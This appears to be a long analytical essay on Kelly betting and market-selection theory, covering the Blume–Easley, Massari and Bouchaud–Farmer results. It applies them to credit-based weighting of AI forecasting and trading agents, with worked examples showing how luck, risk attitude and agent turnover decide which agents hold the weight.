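*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a more elaborate additive system. Its "boundedly rational inductive agents" learn to make good decisions without enough computing power to work out every consequence. Each agent contains many hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option for every decision and promise a reward between 0 and 1.

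The paper shows how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure reward of 0.55 and a lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis that recommends the lottery and promises 0.59 gains 0.01 on average whenever it wins the auction, so it can keep bidding. One that recommends the lottery but promises 0.7 loses 0.1 on average and runs short of wealth. A third that recommends the sure reward and promises 0.55 always breaks even, but the first outbids it, so the agent learns to choose the lottery. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if such a lottery is always on offer, and the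 agent can easily identify it and compute its expected reward, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the lottery's expected reward.

An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth might choose differently. If it had only 1 credit, it would take the sure 0.55, because the expected logarithm is 0.44 for that option and 0.42 for the lottery.

The difference comes from how the auction tracks wealth. Rewards add to a hypothesis's wealth and payments subtract from it, but no promise can exceed 1, so a hypothesis with 1,000 credits can bid no more than one with 1 credit. The hypotheses also receive an allowance. In one version, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) credits in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that runs out of wealth can always try again.

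The allowance could let bad hypotheses overestimate rewards forever, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the hypotheses together receive about 12.3 credits. The agent's estimates can exceed its actual rewards by at most that total, an average of about 0.012 a round.

If an operator used such accounts for AI agents, each agent's influence would follow its average reward. The accounts don't penalise risk, so if a rare disaster is worse than its effect on the average suggests, the operator has to build that into the reward.

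### Is the Kelly bet rational?

Compounding gives Kelly bettors the wealth in the long run, but that doesn't make Kelly betting rational. The economist Paul Samuelson argued against it for decades, and Ziemba (2016) answers him point by point in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. Samuelson didn't dispute that Kelly bettors almost certainly get ahead eventually, but he argued that people should maximise their own expected utility, which the Kelly bet does only if their utility is logarithmic. He also insisted that no run of bets, however long, guarantees a Kelly bettor a better retirement fund.

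Ziemba accepts both points. He was a long-standing colleague of Edward Thorp, the mathematician who first used Kelly's formula to win at blackjack, and he counts Thorp on his side of the debate. Thorp had helped to prove that different utility functions lead to different best bets. They favor the Kelly bet for practical reasons, because it usually produces very high growth and cautious investors can stake a fixed fraction of it.

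Ziemba illustrates both the growth and the danger by simulating a bettor who starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent of the stake. The simulation runs 1,000 times.

| Result | Kelly bet | Half the Kelly bet |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Mean final wealth | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Runs that lost at least half the money | 84 | 10 |
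| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Stiffelman takes a stronger position than Ziemba. He argues that the information theorist Tom Cover showed that the Kelly bet is objectively optimal, because it maximises long-term wealth, minimises the risk of ruin and is the best strategy against a competitor even in the short run. The claim about ruin is hard to accept if ruin includes bettors losing most of their money. In Ziemba's simulation, full Kelly bettors lost at least half their money eight times as often as those who staked half as much.

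Abram Demski, who also worked on the auction above, thinks that most arguments for the Kelly bet tacitly assume logarithmic utility. In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, he first considers the idea that repeated betting justifies the Kelly bet. Someone who values money linearly should stake everything on a favourable bet, however many more bets follow, because maximising expected money at the end requires maximising it at every step. That person will almost certainly go broke, but by their own preferences the tiny chance of a vast fortune is worth the risk.

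Demski also rejects planning for the typical outcome. In his example, a player starts with $100 and bets on heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and a winning bet returns three times the stake. Staking half their money each time doubles it on heads and halves it on tails, so 50 heads leave the player with $100. But 51 heads give $400 and 49 give $25, which average $212.50. Someone who maximises the median disregards such differences and how bad the worst 49 per cent of outcomes are.

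Demski had expected that anyone with many bets ahead would act as if their utility were logarithmic. A result by the economist Jan Mossin changed his mind. People with constant relative risk aversion can treat each bet as if it were their last, so having many bets ahead does not move them towards the Kelly bet. The γ = 2 agent stakes 10 per cent whether it has one round left or a hundred. Demski still calls the Kelly bet a decent rule of thumb, because people's utility seems to be roughly logarithmic in money.

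Eden and colleagues don't take a position on whether people should let very unlikely outcomes guide them. They note that some philosophers consider it fanatical to chase negligible chances of enormous rewards.

Demski finds the competitive argument hardest to dismiss. It doesn't require logarithmic utility, and it is the most relevant to weights because an agent's weight depends on how its credit compares with everyone else's. He accepts the claim that no other strategy can beat the Kelly bet more than half the time, but this is not quite right for a single bet. At the odds in the first example, an agent that stakes 21 per cent finishes slightly ahead of the Kelly bettor whenever the bet wins, which is 60 per cent of the time.

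A limit on large leads does hold, however. If a rival stakes a fraction f, the expected ratio of its credit to the Kelly bettor's after one round is

0.6(1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4(1 − f)/0.8 = 1.

The ratio has an expected value of 1 after any number of rounds, however much the rival stakes. A quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of 1 has at most a 1/k chance of reaching k. The earlier limit therefore holds no matter how boldly the rival bets, and its chance of getting 100 times ahead of a perfect forecaster is at most 1 per cent.

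## When saving decisions remove the effect of risk attitude

The over-bettor decides only how much to stake. People with money also decide how much to spend now and how much to save. In economic models that include this second decision, and in which agents can bet on every event, risk attitude has no effect on who survives.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, revisited the 1992 finding that inaccurate agents can win if nobody places Kelly bets. He proved that if agents choose their own saving and are equally patient, those who predict accurately end up with the wealth. Blume and Easley extended this in 2006 to any allocation of consumption in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In such allocations, an agent's survival depends only on its beliefs and patience.

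### Why curvature drops out

Both results require a complete market. For a patch that either passes or fails its tests, the market is complete if agents can buy one claim that pays 1 credit after a pass and another that pays 1 credit after a failure. An agent that wants 2 credits after a pass and 5 after a failure buys two of the first claim and five of the second. If the only asset on sale paid 2 credits after a pass and 1 after a failure, no amount of it would give an agent more credits after a failure than after a pass.

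Economists measure patience by a discount factor, β. An agent with β = 0.9 values a benefit next round at 90 per cent of the same benefit now. Let Pᵢ be the probability that agent i gave to everything that has happened up to round t, and let cᵢ be what it consumes in that round. When it made its plans, the value it placed on one more credit in this situation was

βᵢᵗ Pᵢ uᵢ′(cᵢ),

where uᵢ′ is its marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more consumption. In a complete market, every agent can buy that credit in advance at the same price, and each buys until its value is proportional to the price. Dividing one agent's condition by another's removes the price:

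uⱼ′(cⱼ)/uᵢ′(cᵢ) = K × (βᵢᵗ Pᵢ)/(βⱼᵗ Pⱼ),

where K is a constant that depends on how much each agent started with.

If the two agents are equally patient, the right-hand side is K times the ratio of their likelihoods, which also governs the relative wealth of two Kelly bettors. When agent i is more accurate, this ratio grows without limit. The left-hand side must grow with it, so either j's marginal utility rises without limit or i's falls to zero. If total consumption is bounded, so is i's consumption, and i's marginal utility can't fall below some positive level. Agent j's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if its consumption shrinks to zero.

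The argument assumes that extra consumption always adds utility, but less with each unit, and that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. It doesn't depend on how quickly marginal utility falls, which is what risk aversion measures.

Risk attitude does affect how fast a mistaken agent's consumption falls. If the true probability is 0.6 and the agent believes 0.55, the relative entropy of its belief is 0.0051. With constant relative risk aversion γ, the logarithm of its consumption eventually falls by about 0.0051/γ a round. Consumption therefore falls by about 1 per cent a round for a bold agent with γ = ½ and about a quarter of 1 per cent for a cautious one with γ = 2.

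Blume and Easley's theorems also cover changing probabilities. Massari corrected their paper in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013), but the result for a constant probability needs only the law of large numbers and a finite number of agents. Massari found in *Market selection in large economies* (2019) that risk attitude matters again with a continuum of agents.

For agents that learn, survival also depends on how fast they learn. Suppose one agent has to estimate a single unknown quantity and an equally patient rival has to estimate three. Both may eventually learn the true probabilities, but Blume and Easley show that the rival still vanishes because it learns more slowly. The ratio of the first agent's likelihood to the rival's grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

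### How saving makes up for bad bets

The over-bettor can survive here even though it loses wealth on its bets, and an example shows where the wealth comes from. Suppose an agent with nearly all the wealth believes an event has probability 0.5, so that bets are at even odds. A much smaller agent knows that the probability is 0.6. Total consumption is constant, and both agents have a discount factor of 0.9. The table compares three risk attitudes for the smaller agent. It stakes a share of what it saves, and its growth is measured relative to the larger agent, which saves 90 per cent of its wealth.

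| Risk aversion γ | Stake | Growth from bets | Share of wealth saved | Growth from saving | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 50% | −0.034 | 98.3% | +0.089 | +0.055 |
| 1 | 20% | +0.020 | 90.0% | 0 | +0.020 |
| 2 | 10% | +0.015 | 89.5% | −0.005 | +0.010 |

The agent in the top row makes the same bets as the over-bettor and loses on them at the same rate. But it also expects excellent returns on its investments and is patient, so it spends less than 2 per cent of its wealth each round, while the over-bettor spends 10 per cent. The extra saving more than covers its losses.

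In this standard utility function, γ determines how much an agent dislikes both risk and uneven consumption over time. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2019) shows that the effects of betting and saving offset each other because of this link. In the example, total growth equals the rival's relative entropy divided by γ, so it is positive for any risk attitude.

### Unequal patience

If the agents differ in patience, each has a survival index,

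ln β − relative entropy,

and any agent whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. An impatient agent spends its winnings too quickly. If an agent that knows the true probability of 0.6 has a discount factor of 0.95, a rival that believes 0.55 needs a discount factor of only about 0.955 to drive it out. The price then settles at 0.55, although it would have settled at 0.6 if the two had been equally patient.

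When agents have equal indices, wealth can keep shifting between them. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and two equally patient agents believe 0.4 and 0.6. They are equally accurate, so they take turns holding nearly all the wealth, and the price keeps returning close to 0.4 and close to 0.6. Blume and Easley show that when an event has four or more possible outcomes, an agent can vanish despite sharing the highest index, if its beliefs lie between those of the others who share it.

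### Markets that lack some bets

When agents cannot bet on every event, a mistaken agent may win by saving too much. Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset, which two traders buy from a third. One buyer correctly expects 2 credits back for every credit invested, while the other wrongly expects 3. Both have γ = ½ and the same discount factor, about 0.35. With these expectations, the first saves 25 per cent of its wealth and the second saves 37.5 per cent.

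Both actually earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 relative to the other buyer's each round. Ten rounds after the two have equal wealth, the buyer with correct beliefs has only 1.7 per cent of their combined wealth. It knows the other is wrong but cannot profit from this. If it could sell the optimist a claim that paid only when the asset returned 3, it would collect the price and never have to pay. In a version of the example where both buyers think both returns are possible, adding such claims makes the optimist vanish.

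Blume and Easley credit Sandroni with pointing out that incomplete markets still favour accurate agents with logarithmic utility. This can't mean that such agents always win, because at the returns in the example, a logarithmic buyer with the same patience would save 35 per cent, less than the optimist saves.

### Growing and shrinking economies

The proof also needs a limit on total consumption. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, Blume and Easley find that agents with constant relative risk aversion have a different index, which ranks them in the same order as

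ln β − relative entropy − γg.

Risk aversion now puts an agent at a disadvantage when the economy grows. Suppose the accurate agent has γ = 2, the agent that believes 0.55 has γ = 1, and they are equally patient. If the economy grows by more than about 0.5 per cent a round, the mistaken agent drives out the accurate one. In a shrinking economy, risk aversion is an advantage because γg is negative.

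An agent with a high γ wants steady consumption, so if it expects to be richer later, it spends more now. Blume and Easley note that this would happen even in an economy with no uncertainty, and they consider it misleading to read γ as risk aversion here.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, also finds that survival depends on accuracy, patience and risk aversion together. His investors disagree about the economy's average growth rate. If they all have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs cannot survive in the limit. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, adds investors whose satisfaction depends on a general standard of living. He too finds that less risk-averse investors survive in a growing economy, with risk aversion adjusted for this dependence.

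*Market selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2017) finds that when two agents have the same utility function and patience, the inaccurate one vanishes if either total consumption or relative risk aversion is bounded. An economy that grows forever can meet the second condition, so this finding seems to conflict with the results above. But Yan lets the agents' utility functions and patience differ. When these are equal, the γg term is the same for everyone and does not affect the ranking.

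The bound on risk aversion is still needed. Suppose both agents have the utility function −exp(−c). Their relative risk aversion then equals their consumption, so it rises without limit as they get richer. The first-order condition now determines the difference between their consumption levels instead of the ratio. For beliefs of 0.6 and 0.55, that difference grows by an average of 0.0051 credits a round. If total consumption starts at 100 credits and grows by 1 per cent a round, it reaches about 2.1 million after 1,000 rounds, while the accurate agent's lead has increased by only about 5 credits. Each agent consumes almost exactly half of the total, and both survive.

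### Separating risk from time

In a utility function with a single γ, an agent that tolerates risk must also tolerate uneven consumption over time. Economists often use Epstein-Zin utility instead, which sets these two tolerances separately. One parameter measures risk aversion, and another, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, measures how readily an agent postpones consumption when it expects a better return.

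If this elasticity is 1, an agent saves the same share of its wealth whatever it expects to earn. The over-bettor in the table above would then save 90 per cent instead of 98.3, and its wealth would shrink by about 3.4 per cent a round relative to its rival's. It would probably vanish, even though it knows the true probability. But if it started with nearly all the wealth, its belief would set the price at 0.6, and a rival with logarithmic utility that believed the probability was 0.5 would lose at that price. Either agent can therefore win, depending on which one gets far enough ahead.

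Mistaken agents can also have a systematic advantage. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) studies two types of agent that have Epstein-Zin preferences but different beliefs. For broad ranges of plausible parameters, the less accurate agents dominate or both types survive.

QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on his paper, gives formulas for checking particular cases. Take two agents with a risk aversion of 4 and an elasticity of 1, in an economy whose annual growth has a standard deviation of 10 per cent. One knows the average growth rate and the other overestimates it. The formulas give these outcomes:

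| Optimist's error | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than 3.4 percentage points | The optimist dominates |
| 3.4 to 24 percentage points | Both survive |
| More than 24 percentage points | The accurate agent dominates |

The optimist benefits because the accurate agent is much more cautious than a Kelly bettor. When the accurate agent owns nearly everything, the risky asset earns about 4 percentage points a year more than a safe one. A Kelly bettor would borrow to invest four times its wealth in the risky asset, but the accurate agent invests only its own wealth. An optimist invests more than that, which brings it closer to the Kelly bet unless its error is extreme.

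De Long and colleagues proposed the same mechanism for their noise traders. Blume and Easley objected that those traders had no effect on prices, but here prices fully reflect the optimist's beliefs as it gets richer. Dindo says that his results, which agree with Borovička's, give the older argument a rational foundation. So De Long and colleagues' conclusion may still hold even though the objection defeats their model.

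### Influence without wealth

An agent with very little wealth can still have a large effect on some prices. Suppose one Kelly bettor holds 99.9 per cent of the wealth and believes that patches fail 1 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Another holds 0.1 per cent and believes they fail half the time. The price of a claim on the next patch failing is about 0.0105, close to the first agent's belief. For a claim that pays only if the next ten patches all fail, the first agent's probability is 10⁻²⁰ and the second's is about one in a thousand. The price, which is the wealth-weighted average of the two, is about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the poorer agent.

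Between Kelly bettors, the effect on any given claim fades as the poorer agent's share keeps falling, but it need not fade in other economies. Kogan and colleagues treat survival and influence on prices as separate questions, because prices depend on both the size of an agent's share of consumption and how much that share fluctuates. Low weights therefore give an operator that combines forecasts less protection when the question is about a rare disaster. An alarmist with one thousandth of the weight can determine the combined estimate, whether the alarmist is wrong or is the only agent that has noticed the danger.

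### Credit for AI agents

Most credit systems for AI agents lack the saving decisions that remove the effect of risk attitude in the theorem. An agent usually can't consume its credit, so in effect it saves everything. An agent that bets too much then can't offset its losses by saving more. Blume and Easley's earlier result for fixed saving rates therefore applies, and it shows that an accurate agent can vanish because it bets too much.

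Letting agents spend credit on computing time, for example, would restore the stronger result only if they also planned their spending over an indefinite future and were equally patient. The language models that bet on football often failed to apply even the staking rules they had discussed, so they seem unlikely to solve this harder problem. If owners decide on withdrawals, differences between owners have the same effect as differences in patience.

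The systems also leave out many bets. If a system only checks whether patches pass their tests, an agent gains nothing from knowing that a patch contains a back door. Even for events the system does check, separate forecasts can hide what an agent knows. Suppose ten patches rely on the same library, so that all ten pass with probability 0.7 and otherwise all ten fail. One agent knows this, but another thinks each patch passes independently with probability 0.7. Both report 0.7 for every patch and receive the same weight, although the first puts the probability of all ten passing at 0.7 and the second puts it below 0.03.

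A complete market in all ten results at once would need 1,024 claims, one for each combination. If the system can instead reveal each result before it asks for the next forecast, two claims per patch are enough. After the first patch passes, the informed agent would report a probability close to 1 for the others and quickly gain weight. This method works only for outcomes that the system eventually observes, which excludes most well-hidden misconduct.

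Many schemes also issue new credit, but that alone doesn't favour bold agents. Growth favours them in Yan's model because it changes how much agents save. If agents have no saving decision, the effect of new credit depends on who receives it. Issuing it in proportion to existing balances leaves every weight unchanged, while sharing it equally protects agents that forecast badly. For example, if a system with two agents increases total credit by 1 per cent each round and splits the increase equally, neither agent's weight can stay below about half a per cent, however poor its record.

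An operator can still select for accuracy, because a system that updates weights from reported probabilities doesn't need agents to choose stakes or savings. But the operator can't rely on agents' other choices to correct a bad risk attitude. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 but reports 0.75 has the same growth rate as the over-bettor, and it can't compensate by spending less because it has no spending to cut.

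## When luck decides who holds the weight

Agents that over-bet almost certainly fall behind eventually, but operators read the weights long before then. When many agents have short records, the highest weight usually goes to one that took large risks and happened to win.

### Two hundred agents and twenty rounds

A simple calculation, not taken from a published study, shows how strong this effect can be. It compares 100 Kelly bettors with 100 over-bettors, all of whom correctly believe that each event they bet on has probability 0.6. Each agent starts with 1 credit and places 20 even-money bets on its own set of events. The Kelly bettors stake 20 per cent of their credit each time, and the over-bettors stake 50 per cent. The last column gives the chance that at least one agent in a group of 100 wins that often.

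| Wins out of 20 | Kelly bettor's credit | Over-bettor's credit | Chance among 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.5 | almost 100% |
| 16 | 7.6 | 41 | 99.5% |
| 17 | 11 | 123 | 80% |
| 18 | 17 | 369 | 30% |
| 20 | 38 | 3,325 | 0.4% |

A typical agent wins 12 of its 20 bets, which leaves an over-bettor with half its starting credit. But an over-bettor with 16 wins has more credit than a Kelly bettor with 20, and there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one over-bettor wins at least 16. An operator that picks the richest of the 200 agents will therefore almost always pick an over-bettor. Over the next 20 rounds, that agent will probably lose about half its credit.

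The over-bettors also tend to hold most of the weight as a group. Their expected total is 673 credits, about 75 per cent of the whole, against 219 for the Kelly bettors. Their actual total varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 405 credits. An operator who infers each agent's belief from its stake would put the over-bettors' belief at 0.75. At the expected totals, the combined estimate is then about 0.71, even though every agent knows the probability is 0.6.

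The operator can avoid this mistake with the same 20 rounds of data by averaging the logarithm of credit within each group. The Kelly bettors then typically lead by about four standard errors, because one lucky agent can no longer outweigh 99 unlucky ones. But the operator has to know which agents follow the same staking rule.

### How long the lucky stay ahead

If a Kelly bettor and an over-bettor have equally good records, the over-bettor is richer only if they both won more than 67.8 per cent of their bets. The luckiest of 100 agents is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. By the normal approximation, its win rate after T rounds is about

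0.6 + 2.5 √(0.24/T),

which falls to 67.8 per cent when T is about 246. The richest Kelly bettor therefore overtakes the richest over-bettor only after some 250 rounds.

The Kelly bettors need longer to take the lead in larger populations, because the luckiest agent is further from the average. With 10 agents of each type, they take the lead after about 93 rounds. With 1,000 of each it takes about 410 rounds, and with a million of each about 930. The time grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of agents, so even a huge population only delays their lead.

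### Records of language-model agents

Luck can account for much of the real record of a trading agent built on a language model. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade 56 large American stocks in replays of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Rerunning a model with a different random seed changed its return by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart.

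Wang also estimated each run's alpha, which is the return left after accounting for the market and common investment styles. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The standard error for a single run was about 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent with a true alpha of 3 points would need about 23 years of trading for that alpha to equal two standard errors.

In a second test, Wang swapped the stock in each decision for a random one from the same sector. Seven runs did better than 95 per cent of their random versions, and six did worse than 95 per cent of them. Chance alone would put four or five runs in each group. The results were therefore spread a little wider than chance would give, by about as much at the bottom as at the top.

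If a record reflects skill, agents that do well in one period should tend to do well in the next. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no such tendency among user-created agents trading cryptocurrency derivatives. The correlation between agents' ranks in successive periods was 0.018. The researchers also ran identical setups on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in one pair, one version lost $88 while the other gained $21. Weighting these agents by past profit would have rewarded luck.

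Financial markets are a hard test of skill because prices already reflect most of what traders know. Differences in the ability to fix software may well last longer. But the problem extends beyond trading. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examines public results for many kinds of agent and concludes that when two agents rank close together, the results often don't justify calling one better than the other.

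### Skill and luck in a very large market

In all these cases, more rounds would eventually reveal the better agents. But Massari showed that when a market contains enough different beliefs, the agents that know the truth may not have an advantage even after endless rounds.

He defines skill and luck using an agent's likelihood, which is the probability it gave to everything that has happened so far. An agent has skill if the ratio of its likelihood to the true probability of that history is certain to stay above zero in the long run. An agent is lucky if it has no skill but the ratio stays above zero anyway in the history that actually occurs, so luck, unlike skill, depends on events.

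This definition of luck is strict, because any particular unskilled agent has zero probability of being lucky. Finitely many zero probabilities add up to zero, so a market with finitely many types of belief almost certainly contains no lucky agent. But a market with a continuum of types, one for every number between 0 and 1, can be certain to contain a lucky agent.

Massari illustrates this with a fair coin. Before t tosses there are 2ᵗ traders, each certain of a different sequence of heads and tails. One of them will have given the actual sequence a probability of 1, which is 2ᵗ times its true probability. Suppose there are ten tosses, these 1,024 traders share half of all wealth equally, and another trader, who knows the coin is fair, has the other half. If they all place Kelly bets, the price of heads stays at 0.5 for all ten tosses, so the informed trader never bets. After ten tosses,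 the trader whose sequence came up has half of all wealth. If that trader is equally certain about the eleventh toss, the price of the outcome it expects rises to 0.75.

The lucky trader in this example never gets closer to the truth. Massari's theorems exclude the case because an infinite version has too many distinct beliefs for a market equilibrium to exist. His main example is a Pólya urn, which starts with one white ball and one red. In each round, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents before every draw, so they always know the true probability of red. Each unskilled trader wrongly believes that this probability never changes, and there is one such trader for every value between 0 and 1.

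The proportion of red balls gradually settles, however, and is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the urn behaves exactly as if its probability of red had been picked at random at the start and then fixed. One unskilled trader has believed in that probability all along. If 700 of the first 1,000 draws are red, the trader who always believed 0.7 has a likelihood about 28 times that of the skilled traders, who correctly started at 0.5 and moved towards 0.7 only as the urn did.

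The average likelihood across all the unskilled traders, though, equals that of the skilled traders. If everyone has logarithmic utility and the unskilled traders start with equal wealth, the two groups keep their shares of total wealth forever, and wealth moves only among the unskilled traders.

### Where risk attitude comes in

With other risk attitudes, one group gains relative to the other. In the complete markets described earlier, a trader's consumption is proportional to its likelihood raised to the power 1/γ. When γ = ½, consumption is proportional to the square of the likelihood, which helps the few lucky traders more than it hurts the many unlucky ones.

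Suppose the skilled and unskilled groups start by consuming equal amounts. After 700 reds in 1,000 draws, the skilled group consumes about one twentieth as much as the unskilled group if γ = ½, and 3.7 times as much if γ = 2. Whenever γ is below 1, the skilled group's consumption shrinks towards zero relative to the unskilled group's, but slowly. At γ = ½, the ratio halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

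This happens because traders who disagree with the price expect high returns, and those with γ below 1 save more to take advantage of them. In the earlier proof, a limit on total consumption made risk attitude irrelevant to survival. That limit doesn't have the same effect here, because each trader in a continuum starts with an infinitesimal share, so its consumption can grow without limit relative to its starting level, as it could in Yan's growing economy.

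Prices still become accurate. After those 1,000 draws, the urn contains 701 red balls out of 1,002, so the true probability of red is 0.6996. The traders who now hold most of the wealth believe it is close to 0.7. Massari proves that, in his model, prices of short-lived claims always become accurate if some group has correct beliefs and all traders are equally patient, even if the group with correct beliefs vanishes.

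The skilled traders lose only if the long-run frequency is itself random. If the probability of red were always 0.6 and they knew it, they would survive. A more varied set of beliefs also makes it harder for an unskilled trader to win by luck. If each unskilled trader has two fixed probabilities of red, one for draws after a red ball and one for draws after a white ball, the lucky trader has to be right about both. The skilled traders then vanish only if γ is below ½.

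With finitely many types, the change is less extreme. Suppose the true probability is drawn at random from 100 fixed values, and each value has one unskilled trader who believes in it. The skilled traders know how the probability is drawn and learn its value by Bayes' rule. Eventually they agree with the one unskilled trader who was right, after which neither gains on the other. But if γ = ½ and the skilled traders began with half of all consumption, their share has fallen to about 1 per cent by then. Blume and Easley's theorem still holds because that share never reaches zero, but an operator reading the weights would hardly notice the difference between 1 per cent and zero.

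In an early draft, *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, Massari (2014) gives a practical reason for studying a continuum. The continuum approximates a market that hasn't run long enough to separate similar strategies.

A system that multiplies weights by reported probabilities matches the case of logarithmic utility. If its agents faced something like the urn, the combined forecast would become accurate, but an informed agent's weight would stay roughly the same as at the start. The rest of the weight would go to whichever stubborn agents had guessed the right number.

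### When new agents keep arriving

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models agents who, unlike Massari's immortal traders, die at random and are replaced by newcomers. Each newcomer starts with a random belief and the same standard wealth. Agents update their beliefs mainly from about the last year of outcomes. They all have logarithmic utility, and by design none is better informed than the others.

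Bouchaud and Farmer simulated a million such agents for 300 years, with weekly bets and an average life of 50 years. The median agent had 39 per cent of a newcomer's wealth, while an agent at the 99th percentile had about nine times a newcomer's wealth and one at the 99.9th percentile had about 50 times. The richest agents had made bold bets that paid off.

Their boldness came from mistaken beliefs, since they all placed what they thought were Kelly bets. Suppose the price is 0.50 and the true probability is 0.52. An agent that believes 0.52 has an expected return of 0.16 per cent a round and a growth rate of 0.08 per cent. An agent that believes 0.60 has five times the expected return, but its growth rate is −1.2 per cent. If all agents lived forever, agents like the second would lose nearly everything. In the simulation, the more accurate agents die before they can benefit, and each week's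 price depends heavily on agents that were right in the past.

The price also becomes less accurate. The true probability in this model is the simple average of everyone's beliefs, while the price is the wealth-weighted average. The two differ by less than 1 per cent much of the time, but the gap sometimes exceeds 15 per cent. Massari's prices, by contrast, became accurate, so the arrival of new agents makes a real difference to the combined forecast.

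This result could apply to software tests even though the probability of passing doesn't depend on opinion. Bouchaud and Farmer consider the replacement of agents essential to their result and the influence of opinion secondary. An outside process that followed the same equation would give the same results. They also find that a wealth tax or an inheritance tax reduces inequality and makes prices more informative. An operator could imitate such a tax by regularly moving every weight part of the way back towards an equal share.

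Replacing agents also protects over-bettors. If the operator replaces all 200 agents from the first example every 100 rounds, and each newcomer starts with 1 credit, an over-bettor will probably be the richest agent at the end of each generation, because the Kelly bettors never get the 250 rounds they need.

Random retirement has a similar effect. Let δ be an agent's chance of retiring in any round, and let a new agent of the same type take its place with 1 credit. In a very large population, the share of agents with more than W credits eventually falls off as W^(−μ), where μ is the positive solution of

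(1 − δ)[0.6(1 + f)^μ + 0.4(1 − f)^μ] = 1.

A lower μ means more very rich agents. If agents last 20 rounds on average, μ is 0.76 for over-bettors and 1.20 for Kelly bettors, so nearly all the richest agents are over-bettors. If they last 100 rounds, μ is 0.42 for over-bettors and 0.37 for Kelly bettors, and Kelly bettors take the top places. The lead switches at an average life of about 77 rounds.

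### Copies that share their luck

Operators can also copy successful agents, which isn't possible with people in a market. Suppose an operator runs equal numbers of Kelly bettors and over-bettors for 20 rounds, then creates a new generation in which each type's share of the agents equals its share of the total credit. Every new agent starts again with 1 credit.

In a very large population with separate bets, each type's total matches its expected value. Each generation therefore multiplies the ratio of over-bettors to Kelly bettors by (1.1/1.04)²⁰, or about 3.1. After three generations, about 97 per cent of the agents are over-bettors, and the Kelly bettors never recover. Copying makes the system select for expected credit instead of growth.

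The opposite happens if all the agents bet on the same events. Agents of the same type then have identical records, so no lucky members raise the type's total. After three generations in which 36 of the 60 bets win, only about 4 per cent of the agents are over-bettors.

Shared luck can also endanger good agents. In Kuhle (2015), *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, agents choose one of two technologies each round, and competition eliminates everyone who picked the one that turned out worse. Rational agents always choose the technology more likely to win, so they all disappear the first time it loses. If that technology wins 90 per cent of the time, the rational agents have a 12 per cent chance of lasting 20 rounds. Each agent that chooses at random is more likely to fail, but a large enough group of them always leaves some survivors.

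The result depends on a single failure eliminating an agent. Kelly bettors keep some credit in reserve unless they are certain of winning, so shared bad luck shrinks their credit without eliminating them. But an operator that removes every agent below a set score reinstates Kuhle's rule, and could remove all the copies of its best model after one bad week.

Agents built on the same language model share some of their luck. In one fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, 86 of the 91 agents active on one day in July 2026 ran on the same model. In another fleet, where every agent ran on the same model, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same cryptocurrency token within an hour.

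But copies of a model don't always make the same choices. Barton and colleagues gave models the same trading situations three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 per cent of the situations, and two Qwen models changed theirs in about 90 to 95 per cent. An operator therefore can't assume that copies' records are either independent or identical.

### How many rounds an AI agent gets

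Language models have short working lives. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put the time from release to retirement at 6–12 months, down from 18–24. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. Its *Model deprecations* page gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest tentative retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2. Models can also lose users before retirement. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) reports that, in scientific research, models released after 2022 reach peak use within one to two years, compared with three to four for those released before 2020.

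Whether that is long enough depends on how often the system scores an agent. An agent that gets 20 results a day reaches 250 rounds in less than two weeks, so a Kelly bettor would probably lead a group of 200 well before the models retired, as long as each agent kept its credit throughout. But an agent that gets one result a week, like the agents in Wang's study, which decided weekly, has only about 50 results after a year. If it bets as in the first example, luck determines who leads for its entire life.

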